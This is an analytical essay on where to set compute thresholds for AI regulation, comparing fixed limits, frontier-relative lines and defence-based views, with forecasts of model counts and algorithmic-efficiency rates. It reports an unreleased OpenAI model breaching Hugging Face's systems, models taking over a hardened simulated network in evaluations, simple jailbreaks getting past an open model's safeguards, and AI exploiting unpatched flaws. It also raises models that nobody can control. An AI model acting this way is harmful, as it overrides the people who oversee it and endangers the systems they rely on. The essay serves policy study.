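The draft would stop much work that MIRI considers safe. MIRI judges that none of the 50 to 100 models above 10²⁴ FLOP was dangerous in the relevant sense, yet the draft would make it illegal to train a new one of that size. MIRI acknowledges that setting the line too low would forgo "a huge amount of value".

MIRI's reply starts from the uncertainty about how much compute would produce ASI. It compares the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the right decision is to brake hard. Stopping too late could mean losing everything, with no way to undo the mistake, whereas people could still have the benefits lost by stopping too early at a later time.

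The fog comparison is a good reason to stay below any level that might be dangerous, but it doesn't establish how far below. It would justify a limit of 10²³ or 10²² FLOP just as well. The case for 10²⁴ in particular rests on the observation that models of about that size have caused no catastrophe, together with the allowance for software progress. The reply also depends on how likely a catastrophe is. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% chance of human extinction is unacceptable. A reader who thinks the chance from models slightly better than today's is one in a million could accept the fog comparison and still find the limit too strict.

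The draft eases the burden of its restrictions in several ways. People could keep using existing models and adapt them up to the post-training limit. The technical body could grant exceptions for activities such as safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology, including runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Research on specific applications would remain legal as long as it didn't advance general abilities.

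Small teams doing harmless work would still face heavy requirements. The team in the earlier example, which spends $100,000 on a 10²³ FLOP run, would be well below the prohibited level. But it would have to submit its code and data, use only approved methods, and have inspectors representing the United States and China visit its facility and approve the run in writing. A company spending millions might accept the delay, but for the small team the inspection could cost more than the entire training run. The draft does allow a presumption of approval for activities that the technical body considers safe, so the number of small groups that could continue would depend largely on how freely the body granted it.

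## The case for measuring against the frontier

A team that spends $100,000 on training is probably doing work that a richer developer did years ago. Those who measure risk against the frontier would instead have inspectors visit the few companies whose next model may be more capable than any so far. They can accept that small teams improve every year, because a leader will usually have reached any given ability first, which lets the authorities see it early and in few places.

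### Leaders meet new dangers first

In Pilz and colleagues' model, the developers who spend the most on compute reach each ability first. The researchers expect this to hold for dangerous abilities too, most of which probably need high general ability. One of their examples is GPT-4, the first model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, which showed previously unknown abilities in mathematical reasoning and coding.

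Events in 2026 fit this picture. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI, a leading laboratory, determined that its upcoming system Astra might have reached a critical threshold for cybersecurity capabilities. Another unreleased OpenAI model had breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. After Astra's release, Epoch AI ranked it first on its index of general capability, with 166 points to 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1.

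This evidence is biased because leading laboratories test their models for dangerous abilities far more thoroughly than anyone tests a small team's. It also shows that the frontier is a group of models. Epoch AI scored Fable 5.1 at 167 and Astra at 164 on software engineering, which is closer to hacking than general ability is. A regulator who watched only the top model on the general index could miss the one that is best at a particular dangerous task.

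The leaders also tend to stay ahead, because they gain from the same efficiency improvements as everyone else. Pilz and colleagues add that some abilities become useful only once performance passes a certain point, as when language models began to write coherently enough to power chatbots. A large investor is likely to pass such a point first, and few others will have the ability until efficiency improves further. Until then, a regulator knows nearly everyone who could misuse it.

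The distance from the frontier can also matter in itself. Pilz and colleagues mention trading and law as activities where the result depends on being better than an opponent. A trading model that beat every rival in 2023 may lose money in 2026 because its rivals have improved. If attacks on computer networks work the same way, their danger depends on how good the defenders' models are, and therefore on how far the attacker is behind the frontier. But this argument applies only to harms that someone can defend against.

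### What governments would do with the leaders' head start

Pilz and colleagues conclude that governments can reduce the most serious dangers, "at least for a time", by supervising the large compute investors. They want governments to require developers of large models to test for dangerous capabilities and assess the risks, monitor large-scale deployment, and intervene quickly when a model causes harm. Compute also limits how many copies of a model a developer can run, so supervising large clusters covers widespread use as well as training. A few cloud providers probably own much of the world's AI compute, and they could check who their customers are and shut down harmful models. Pilz and colleagues cite as a precedent Amazon's cloud service dropping the social media site Parler in 2021, after the attack on the US Capitol.

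Pilz and colleagues emphasize the period between a leading developer's discovery of a dangerous capability and its spread to malicious or careless people. If leaders have to share what they find, governments can use this period to prepare. Development is also easiest to stop then. Alaga and Schuett propose that frontier developers pause together when they encounter capabilities they consider too dangerous. Pilz and colleagues think such a pause is likely to work only while few actors have the capability, because the access effect gradually gives it to more of them.

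The words "at least for a time" limit the conclusion a good deal. Pilz and colleagues assume that the worst risks come from the most capable models and that training compute determines how capable a model is. Even under those assumptions, a government learns from a leading developer that a particular ability exists and is dangerous, and that ability is a fixed capability level. To know how long it has to prepare, the government must estimate when others will reach the same level. Watching the frontier is therefore a good way to find the danger level, but a small team's distance from the frontier doesn't show when the team will reach that level.

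### How many models a regulator would have to watch

The practical case rests on staff numbers. Clark (2024), in *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?*, predicted that the EU's 10²⁵ FLOP threshold would require it to regulate far more companies than it had expected. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, reasoned that very few American companies had spent $100 million on a single training run, but many companies had spent more than $10 million, probably including Mistral in France.

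The count has since grown quickly. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* reports over 30 publicly announced models by June 2025, with about two new ones a month during 2024. Epoch AI's list behind that figure has 33 models from twelve developers, including Mistral, Saudi Aramco, ByteDance and Huawei.

In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (April 2025), Kumar and Manning forecast how many models will exceed fixed thresholds of training compute. They used Epoch AI's data on notable models released from 2017 to 2023 to model how training compute would be distributed across the models released from 2024 to 2028. By the end of 2028, they expect 103 to 306 models above 10²⁵ FLOP and 45 to 148 above 10²⁶ (90% intervals).

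They propose a frontier-relative threshold instead, which they call "frontier-connected". If it is set at a tenth of the compute of the largest training run, their median forecast is that 14 to 16 models a year will exceed it.

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) finds a fairly consistent pattern since 2010, in which a few models use nearly as much compute as the largest and many use much less. This pattern shifts upward as the largest training runs grow, so a threshold set at a fixed fraction of the largest run covers about the same number of models each year, while one set at a fixed number of operations covers more and more. In 2023, only the very largest runs reached 10²⁵ FLOP. By February 2025, when xAI released Grok 3, that was less than a fortieth of the compute used in the largest run.

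Only the beginning of the forecast has been tested so far. A November 2026 copy of Epoch AI's list still stopped at models from mid-2025, so it has no count for 2026. The list has 33 models, and the total would have to grow by 1.7 to 6.5 a month to fall within Kumar and Manning's interval for 10²⁵ FLOP. At the 2024 rate of two a month, it would reach about 117, near the bottom of the interval. Epoch AI lists another 22 models that it believes are below 10²⁵ FLOP but can't confidently rule out, and counting them all would raise the figure to 139.

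Epoch AI's own projection for 10²⁶ FLOP is about 30 models by the start of 2027 and 235 by 2030, with 61 in a conservative scenario and 528 in an aggressive one. Steady growth between the two median figures gives about 120 at the end of 2028, well inside Kumar and Manning's range. Both forecasts use Epoch AI's data, so their agreement is weaker support than it looks.

The forecasts agree less well on the number of models near the frontier. Epoch AI expects 11 models in 2030 to use more than a tenth of the largest run's compute. It expects that number to grow by 11% a year, which implies about seven models in 2025 and nine in 2028, roughly half of Kumar and Manning's figure. Epoch AI calls the historical trend weak, and its scenarios for 2030 range from 3 models to 56, so a frontier-relative threshold doesn't guarantee that only a few models will be covered.

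A regulator would probably need far fewer examiners with a threshold that moves with the frontier than with a fixed one. On Epoch AI's median projection, about 115 new models would pass 10²⁶ FLOP in 2029 alone. If a proper examination took one person a year, a regulator with a fixed threshold at that level would need about 115 examiners for that year's models. With a threshold at a tenth of the largest training run, it would need about 15, even on Kumar and Manning's higher count. Epoch AI concludes that any rule based on compute must either cover a large number of models or raise its threshold over time.

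### One large run can move the line

A frontier-relative threshold depends on the single largest run, so it moves in jumps. The table applies the three fractions in Kumar and Manning's forecasts to Epoch AI's list, taking Grok 3, at 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, as the largest run. The table omits eight OpenAI and Google models for which Epoch AI gives no compute figure.

| Line | Compute at the line (FLOP) | Models above it, of 25 with estimates |
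|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁵ | 25 |
| 1.5 orders of magnitude below Grok 3 | 1.45 × 10²⁵ | 19 |
| 1 order of magnitude below | 4.6 × 10²⁵ | 6 |
| 0.5 orders of magnitude below | 1.45 × 10²⁶ | 2 |

The six models above a tenth come from Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. This result suits someone who wants a short list of companies to supervise, and it doesn't change if some of the eight models without estimates also belong above a tenth.

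But the list was much longer just before Grok 3. The largest run with an estimate was then Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, at 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and every model on the list exceeds a tenth of that, 5 × 10²⁴. Grok 3 would have raised the line about ninefold in a day. Of the already announced models with estimates, only Gemini 1.0 Ultra would have stayed above it. GPT-4 would have dropped below it, although nothing about GPT-4 had changed.

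The regulator would also have to know the size of the largest run, which developers often don't publish. Epoch AI describes its estimates as accurate to within a factor of 3 when it is confident and a factor of 30 when it is speculating. The table shows that moving the line by a factor of about three can triple the number of models above it. A law could require developers to report their compute, which would remove most of this uncertainty for the companies that comply. The law could instead rank models, which wouldn't require an exact figure for the largest run. Epoch AI's database does this, labeling a model as frontier if it was among the top ten by training compute at its release.

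### Safeguards that depend on a rival

A laboratory can also judge danger relative to others when it decides how to guard its own models. The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (15 April 2025) uses fixed capability thresholds to assess whether a model poses a risk of severe harm. However, when OpenAI announced this version, it said it might adjust its requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

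OpenAI attached four conditions to any such adjustment. It would first confirm that the risk landscape had changed and publicly acknowledge the adjustment. It would also have to find that the adjustment didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. Fortune (2025) reported that this provision drew criticism when the framework appeared.

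The clause is based on the idea that a model's danger is what it adds to the models people can already use. This can be right for misuse, because somebody who wants help with a cyberattack will choose the least guarded model that is good enough, and a second unguarded model of the same ability gives them little they didn't have. The idea doesn't apply to a model that might act against people on its own initiative. If each of two such models has an independent 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, releasing the second raises the total risk from 1% to almost 2%, however little it adds to what users can do.

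The clause also applies only when the rival is a frontier developer. It wouldn't cover a small team that released an equally dangerous model without safeguards, although an attacker could use that model just as well. So even the argument about misuse doesn't fully explain why OpenAI chose its competitors' releases as the reference point.

The clause may not last. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) still called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks, but in August the company said it was rewriting the framework, as Axios reported. Its practice has recently become stricter. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, describes pauses in internal training, stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training, and the decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra because the model needed more time to meet the company's safety standards.

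### The team that reaches last year's frontier

The weakness of a rising line is that it exempts anyone who reaches a capability after the leaders have moved on. Suppose the line is a tenth of the largest run and the trends used earlier hold, with the largest run growing fivefold a year and the compute needed for a given capability falling threefold. A developer can then match today's best model with a run below the line after ten months, or after seven if the compute needed falls tenfold a year.

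The small team with $100,000 a year never comes near the line. At the threefold rate, it matches today's best model after 4.6 years, with a run of about 6 × 10²³ FLOP. If the largest run today is 10²⁶ FLOP and the trend continues, the line will by then be at 1.6 × 10²⁸ FLOP, about 26,000 times the size of the team's run. Even if the largest runs stopped growing today, the line would stay at 10²⁵ FLOP, and the team's run would be a sixteenth of that. The team's run would also fall below a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, unless somebody had lowered the limit by then.

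Supporters of the frontier measure can reply that by then researchers will have studied the ability for years, and anyone who wants it can probably get it without training a model. If open models keep trailing closed ones in cyber tasks by the six to seven months that Epoch AI found, people will have been able to download a model with today's best cyber abilities for about four years before the small team trains its own. Inspecting the team would then prevent almost nothing, and the inspectors would do more good at a leading laboratory.

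This reply is strong for abilities that leaders release or that open models soon copy, but it assumes that somebody has already made the dangerous model available. Pilz and colleagues advise frontier developers not to publish the parameters of advanced models without restriction and to share them only with responsible researchers. The more closely the leaders follow that advice, the less the reply applies, because a small team that trains an equivalent model may then be the first to make it available to careless users. OpenAI, for example, kept GPT-6.1 Astra from the public. If a small team matches it years later, the earlier existence of OpenAI's model will not protect anyone.

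The reply also assumes that people who understand a danger can do something about it. Pilz and colleagues consider a leading developer that recognises that nobody can control its model and doesn't deploy it. Falling costs still spread the ability to build such a model, and they think this would greatly increase the risk that someone eventually does. The leader's caution delays the danger, but after that the danger depends on how many groups can reach that level of capability, not on how far behind the frontier they are.

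The leaders also may not understand everything their models can do. Pilz and colleagues warn that some dangerous abilities may become apparent only after many people have access to a model. They also note that individuals and small research groups have a broader range of interests than companies do, and may therefore use an old ability in ways that no company explored. A small team could thus be the first to discover that a capability the leaders considered familiar is dangerous.

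Finally, the leaders may stop advancing. Pilz and colleagues point out that the gap could narrow if frontier developers put safety ahead of further progress. A pause at the frontier, including one imposed by a ban, would leave the line where it is while smaller runs kept getting more out of each operation. At the threefold rate, a run a tenth the size of the largest would match the halted frontier after about two years, yet the regulator's list of companies to watch would not have changed since the day of the pause.

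## The case for measuring against society's defences

A model that can find flaws in hospital software is most dangerous before hospitals install the fixes. After that, an attacker with the same model can do much less. A third position therefore holds that the level of capability that counts as dangerous can rise. A capability may be catastrophic when a leading laboratory first reaches it and tolerable a few years later, if defenders have used the time to prepare. On this view, the risk from a small team depends on whether it gets the capability before the defences are ready.

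### Adaptation buffers

Helen Toner (2025), the author of *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, is a policy researcher who once sat on OpenAI's board. She agrees with people who want strict controls that AI could make it much easier to hack critical infrastructure or release a new bioweapon, that some people would try, and that a single success could kill thousands or millions. But she rejects the conclusion that governments must indefinitely keep models with these capabilities from spreading by tracking chips, locking up parameters and building safeguards into them.

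Her reason is that a fixed capability keeps getting cheaper, so the controls would have to cover more people and smaller computers every year. She asks readers to imagine that a nuclear weapon required less and less uranium. At first inspectors could watch a few enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large enough plot of land, because soil contains traces of uranium. In an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, critics of such controls point out that nuclear nonproliferation has a physical bottleneck, enriched uranium, and still took decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation to enforce.

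Toner wants governments to prepare during what she calls the adaptation buffer, the period between when experts can clearly foresee a dangerous use of AI and when bad actors can get a model that allows it. The buffer can start before any model allows that use. In 2025 she thought it had already started for models that help novices make known pathogens, because OpenAI had reported that its models were close to doing so. Governments can lengthen the buffer by forecasting specific dangers earlier or by delaying the spread of new models for a limited time.

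Against hacking, Toner suggests training the operators of critical infrastructure, building the abilities of the best models into ordinary security software, and planning how an economy would recover from a major attack. Against pathogens, she suggests screening orders for synthetic DNA, investing in vaccines that work against many diseases, stockpiling protective equipment and improving outbreak detection. She says she is no expert in either field and offers these measures, most of which don't need AI, as a sketch.

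Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, define adaptation as reducing the expected harm from a given capability at a given level of diffusion. In this sense, the level of capability that counts as dangerous can rise. If a thousand groups can run a model that breaks into outdated hospital systems, updating those systems reduces the expected harm, even though just as many groups have the same model.

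The argument depends on whether the buffer lasts longer than defenders need to prepare. If it does, the capability is tolerable by the time it spreads. If defenders need two years and the buffer lasts six months, attackers have eighteen months in which the capability is almost as dangerous as it was on the first day. Toner admits that this may happen, because defences may be too hard to build, somebody may find a technique that suddenly makes widely available models better at hacking, or several new threats may arrive within a few years.

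### How long the buffer is

Researchers usually estimate the buffer from the lag between closed models, whose parameters the developer keeps private, and open ones. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists estimates of this lag for general ability. For cyberattacks, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published its tests in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026). Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, did a separate study with ten security professionals, which The Decoder reported in *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* (2026). Lee and Barry (2026) used Epoch AI's cyber index in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

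| Published | Source and subject | Lag of the best open models |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Epoch AI, general ability | about 3 months |
| April 2026 | Lyptus Research, cyberattacks | 5.7 months |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI, general ability | 4 months |
| July 2026 | AISI, cyberattacks, open models from January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| July 2026 | AISI, cyberattacks, two open models from 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
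| October 2026 | Lee and Barry, cyberattacks | 6 to 7 months |

The estimates put the lag at a few months but differ on whether it is shrinking. AISI found that it was for cyber ability, while Epoch AI's figure for general ability rose slightly. The score differences between models are close to the uncertainty in the scores. In May, Epoch AI put the gap at 8 points on its general index, similar to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. But its interval for Kimi K2.6, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 148 to 159, overlapping GPT-5.5's interval of 155 to 166.

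AISI bases its range on two kinds of test. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, which Zhipu AI released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model four months older. AISI also had the models attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which it estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI treats the second result as weaker evidence because it comes from fewer tests, and the networks had no active defenders.

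A lag of a few months can still mean a large difference in ability. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged that GLM-5.2 probably had the highest cyber capabilities of any open model at its release, but was significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. Lyptus Research estimates that the length of the hacking tasks AI can complete has doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, and that open models lag closed ones by the same 5.7 months, so open models can complete tasks about half as long. If that pace continued, defenders who took two years to prepare would face attackers whose models could complete tasks about eighteen times as long as those they had planned for.

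These figures don't show when a small team could train such a model itself, because the leading open models come from companies with far more money. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 took 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and that comparable models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu AI took between 4 and 5 × 10²⁴. At MIRI's price of about a million dollars per 10²⁴ FLOP, the Kimi run would have cost nearly $6 million, or 58 times the yearly budget of the team that spends $100,000. On the earlier chip trend, that $100,000 also buys 1.49 times as much compute each year. If the team's methods were as good as Moonshot's, the 58-fold gap would shrink by a factor of about 4.5 a year if compute needs fall threefold a year, and by a factor of about 15 if they fall tenfold. The team would match Kimi K2.5 after 2.7 years at the threefold rate, or 1.5 years at the tenfold rate. Adding the four-month lag, it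 would match a closed model about three years after its release at the threefold rate, and a little under two at the tenfold rate.

The shorter lag is the one that matters for misuse, but it depends on a few companies being willing to publish their models. If Moonshot and Zhipu AI stopped publishing theirs, the measured lag would start to grow immediately, but the date when a small team could train an equivalent model would barely change.

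The measured lag also leaves out part of the buffer, because AISI counts from the closed model's release, and the laboratory may already have had the model for months by then. Distillation can also make open models look closer to closed ones than they are. In a joint test by AISI and CAISI, Moonshot's later model Kimi K3 trailed the leading American models by a wide margin at turning software flaws into working attacks, and The Decoder suggests distillation as a possible reason. A model trained on a stronger model's answers may match it on general tests but lack skills that the stronger model's developer prevents it from showing.

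### Defenders who got the models first

In April 2026 Anthropic tried to create a buffer by giving its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to selected defenders first, in a programme called Project Glasswing. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) describes Mythos Preview as the first model able to build sophisticated exploits (programs that turn a flaw into a working attack) from start to finish without help. The defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software.

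About five months later, Zhipu AI's GLM-5.3 made similar abilities available to anyone who downloaded it. In simulated tests, simple techniques got past its safeguards 64% to 100% of the time. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, a competitor of Zhipu AI, so their comparison of the two companies' safeguards needs outside confirmation.

The count of 10,000 vulnerabilities doesn't show how many the defenders would have found anyway. A better estimate comes from a paper known here only through a social media post that Mediafax reproduced in *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top* (2026). According to the post, thirteen large American firms with access to Mythos disclosed about 120% more flaws than 267 Chinese technology firms, which Anthropic excludes, but only about 40% more than 26 large firms outside China. Anthropic chose the thirteen firms, which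 may already have been unusually good at security, so the comparison could overstate the effect of access. It could also understate the effect, because independent researchers who had been looking for flaws in those firms' products moved to other companies' software, possibly including that of the comparison firms.

Finding a flaw helps only if users receive the fix before attackers exploit it. Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, using Firefox, whose developers publish some security fixes in the source code before users get the update. GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working exploits for six releases, at about $1,000 each. The exploits need only one click from the victim. A programme that produces thousands of fixes may therefore also show attackers which flaws to exploit before users update.

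In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, the AI researcher Lambert (2026) describes a wave of critical vulnerability disclosures that people called "Black October", and cites a Wall Street Journal report that the specialists who respond to attacks were overstretched. He takes this strain as a sign that the system is working, because more people and money are going into repairs. He also expects the rise in vulnerabilities to take a long time to level off, which would mean D is longer than the five months that Project Glasswing gave defenders.

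Defenders with early access may not have much better tools than attackers for long. Mediafax, citing WIRED, reports that the evaluation company Vals had models break into simulated corporate networks. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol Daybreak, available only to approved users, met about 81% of the objectives, and an open DeepSeek model met 73%. In the harder scenario, OpenAI's model met 27 of 31 objectives and DeepSeek's met 21. Each attempt cost two or three dollars with DeepSeek's model and 17 to 46 dollars with OpenAI's.

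Open models also help defenders whom the laboratories haven't approved. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* (2026), Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's model broke in. Hugging Face's chief executive argues that a system which stops one attack can stop millions more. A critic in the same article calls that overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics within a week, faster than a hospital can.

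### Which dangers the defences can move

The offence-defence balance is whether an advance helps attackers or defenders more. In software this balance can at least be changed, because once a flaw is fixed, no later attacker can use it. Pilz and colleagues suggest that leading developers could use their stronger models to find flaws before weaker models can exploit them. They caution that the defender's model has to be well ahead, which is easier against individuals than against governments or rich companies, and that leading developers may not build defensive tools unless governments pay them to. They add that security software may also need access to sensitive networks and permission to act without waiting for a human, which creates new risks.

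A test by AISI shows that defences that stop one generation of AI models can fail against the next. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that AISI built a simulated company network with strong protections and no deliberately planted route for an attacker. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did not take over the network in any run, but the newer GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra did so in every run they completed. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run cost $168. If open models keep their current lag, anyone will be able to download a model with GPT-6 Astra's abilities about six months after GPT-6 Astra's release.

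AISI switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was monitoring the network for intruders, and a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. A real company with a competent security team might have caught the models. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre said the result doesn't prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, but told organisations to revisit their risk assessments.

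For cyberattacks, the level at which a capability becomes dangerous does move, but at different speeds for different victims. A browser that updates itself may be safe within weeks of a fix, while a hospital with old equipment may stay exposed for years. Until slower organisations update their defences, a capability that threatens them remains about as dangerous as when it first appeared.

Biology gives defenders fewer advantages. Pilz and colleagues point out that even the best model in the world may not easily find a cure for a toxic agent designed by a weaker one, in which case being far ahead in AI offers little protection. Defenders can still control the physical steps. Pilz and colleagues mention limits on laboratory equipment and the screening of DNA orders, which could stop someone who knows how to make a pathogen but can't get the materials. These measures don't depend on having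 a better model, so they can work even if a dangerous one is already public.

Society's defences depend on having time to prepare, and for biology that time may be very short. Some specialised biological tools take so little compute that a small team could train one now. Developers also have no record of how people use a model on their own hardware. The Arms Control Association's *Unleashing AI for Peace* makes this point about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and concludes that safeguards modelled on nuclear inspections no longer suffice. Vaccines and disease monitoring could eventually raise the level of capability at which a model becomes dangerous. Until they exist, that level is in effect fixed, and a model that helps a novice make a pathogen with no effective countermeasure is as dangerous in a small team's hands as in a laboratory's.

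The threshold is also in effect fixed when the danger is a system that nobody can control, but for a different reason. Toner says her argument doesn't cover this case, because people have long experience with powerful tools in bad hands but none with machines more capable than themselves. Stronger models may not help with defence either, since Pilz and colleagues note that if advanced models are hard to control, they may be hard to use as defenders. They conclude that governments may have to restrict such capabilities in advance, because it is hard to predict which ones will have no defence.

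Research could produce a method for making powerful AI systems safe, but the method would protect people only from systems whose developers used it. A small team might skip it out of ignorance or to save money.

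## How fast a fixed capability gets cheaper to train

If nobody publishes a dangerous model first, defenders have until a small team can train one itself. That date depends mainly on the rate of catch-up progress. The earlier tables used rates from 3× to 60× a year, and the wait for the team with $100,000 a year is about three years longer at the slowest rate than at the fastest. The estimates are far apart because researchers have little data and haven't all measured the same thing.

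### Catching up and pushing ahead

Hernandez and Brown (2020) made an early measurement of catch-up progress in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, OpenAI's AlexNet study. They found that the compute needed to train a network to AlexNet's performance fell 44-fold over seven years. Efficiency therefore doubled every 16 months, or improved about 1.7× a year.

Progress at the frontier is how fast better methods improve the best models, for a given growth in compute. It's harder to measure, as Aaron Scher explains in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. Measuring how much 2026 methods add at the largest scale requires knowing how well 2020 methods would have worked with 2026 compute, and nobody has run that experiment. Instead, researchers usually train several models of different sizes with the older methods and extrapolate.

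The two rates can differ in either direction. Distillation helps followers but not leaders, who have no stronger model to learn from. Epoch AI's review of the evidence, an essay by Anson Ho, gives the example of a world where the largest training run has used 10²⁵ FLOP. Distillation would let others match that run's model with less compute, but it wouldn't let anyone surpass it with the same 10²⁵ FLOP. If extra compute adds little at the largest scale, though, leaders may depend heavily on improvements that a small team can't use.

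The rate of catch-up progress is the relevant one for a small team, because the team only has to find the cheapest known way to a result somebody else has already achieved. But several figures that people quote in debates about small teams come from studies of the frontier. Barnett's range of 3× to 60× a year, for example, combines a study of how models learn to predict text with Scher's analysis of followers.

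### Fitting an equation

One way to estimate the rate is to write down an equation that relates compute, time and capability, and fit it to many models at once. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, began with a known formula for a model's loss, its error in predicting the next word:

L = A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ

N is the number of parameters, D is the amount of training text, and the other symbols are constants. A larger model or more text reduces the loss. To account for improving methods, Ho and colleagues then let each parameter and each word of text count for a little more every year. Training takes about 6 × N × D operations, so the yearly growth rates of "effective" parameters and "effective" text add up to the growth rate of effective compute.

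Ho and colleagues gathered results for more than 400 language models, 231 of which had enough detail to use. They compared around 90 versions of the equation by testing how well each predicted the results of models left out of the fit. In their preferred version, the compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months between 2012 and 2023, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is a 2.7-fold fall each year, with an interval of 1.8× to 6.3×, and people usually round it to 3×. When Ho later updated the data, the interval widened to between 1.5× and 64× per year.

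The threefold figure is best treated as a record of past progress. It covers only pre-training, so it leaves out the reasoning training that produced much of the progress after 2023. It is also based on how well models predict ordinary text, which is a very different task from writing a working cyberattack.

Ho and colleagues were cautious about extending the trend. It implies that methods became about 22,000 times more efficient from 2014 to 2023, but no comparison in their data shows a gain of even 10,000 times. They also found no compelling evidence that anyone can train an extremely small model to match a much larger one by applying every modern improvement, which is almost exactly what a small team would be attempting.

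*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which Ho wrote with four colleagues from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, replaces text prediction with tests of ability. Any single test soon becomes too easy, so the researchers combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests into one scale. Each model has a capability C and each test a difficulty, and a model whose capability equals a test's difficulty should score 50%. They then related capability to training compute F:

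C = k × ln(F) + b

Here k measures how much capability a given multiple of compute adds, and b measures the quality of the methods. If b rises by Δb in a year, a developer can gain Δb in capability with the same compute, or reach the old capability with exp(Δb/k) times less compute. The researchers found k = 0.168 and Δb = 0.297, so the compute needed to reach a fixed capability falls by a factor of about 6 a year.

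The estimated fall depends heavily on k, and the estimate of k comes from only twelve models, four in each of three generations of Meta's Llama. Llama 2 gives k = 0.20 and a fall of 4× a year. Llama 3.1 gives k = 0.12 and a fall of 20× a year. The fall is larger because a lower k means that compute adds less capability, so better methods must account for more of the observed improvement. The researchers distrusted the Llama 3.1 figure but had no strong reason to exclude it. With each family's uncertainty included, the range is 1× to 50× a year.

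Other reasonable choices change the central figure just as much. Estimating k from all the models at once gave 2.7× a year for models at the frontier of capability, and a simple regression of capability on compute and release date gave 20×. The main analysis excluded distilled models, which makes it less directly applicable to small teams, but including them changed the result only from 6× to 5×.

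Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, used a different measure of capability. The research organisation METR estimates a model's time horizon, the length of software task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 families, and found that each 1% of extra compute lengthened the horizon by about 0.45%. Software progress is then whatever growth in the horizon compute can't explain:

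growth of software = (growth of horizon)/0.45 − growth of compute

In rough numbers, a horizon that doubles every seven months grows at a continuous rate of about 1.2 a year, and dividing by 0.45 gives 2.6. If training compute grows fourfold a year, it accounts for 1.4 of that, which leaves about 1.2 for software, or a gain of roughly 3.4× a year. The paper's own estimate is 3.5×, with a 95% interval of 2× to 37×. That estimate includes gains from later stages of training, which the 2024 study omits. But if the 0.45 were 0.40, the same calculation would give nearly 5×, and the researchers advise caution because only two model families support the 0.45 figure.

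### Following the cheapest model

The other method needs fewer assumptions. A researcher picks a score, finds the first model that reached it, and then lists every later model that reached it with less compute than any before. The slope of a line through these models is the rate of catch-up progress at that score.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* includes this calculation in an appendix, for ten narrow bands of capability. The yearly fall in training compute ranges from 2× to 400×, with a median of about 10×. The researchers considered the method quite unreliable and used it only as a check. In one of their examples of the problem, OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after xAI released Grok 4, with similar performance and about a fifth of the training compute. Naively extending that fivefold monthly fall over a year would give a fall of 5¹², or about 244 million times.

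Scher thinks this simple method deserves more trust because it uses more models than the twelve that determine k. He took Epoch AI's estimates of training compute for models from 2023 to 2025, keeping only the estimates that Epoch AI rates as confident or likely. He measured capability with the Intelligence Index, which then averaged ten tests and comes from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. He fitted a line at every fifth point on the index.

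| Score on the index | Models on the line | Period | Yearly fall in compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7 | March 2023 to August 2025 | 16× |
| 10 | 3 | March 2023 to April 2024 | 70× |
| 15 | 6 | March 2023 to July 2025 | 11× |
| 20 | 8 | March 2023 to July 2025 | 9× |
| 25 | 7 | July 2024 to July 2025 | 210× |
| 30 | 5 | December 2024 to September 2025 | 17× |
| 35 | 5 | January to September 2025 | 26× |
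| 40 | 6 | January to September 2025 | 17× |
| 45 | 6 | February to September 2025 | 30,000× |
| 50 | 2 | August to September 2025 | 2× |
| 55 | 2 | August to September 2025 | 11× |
| 60 | 2 | August to September 2025 | 6× |

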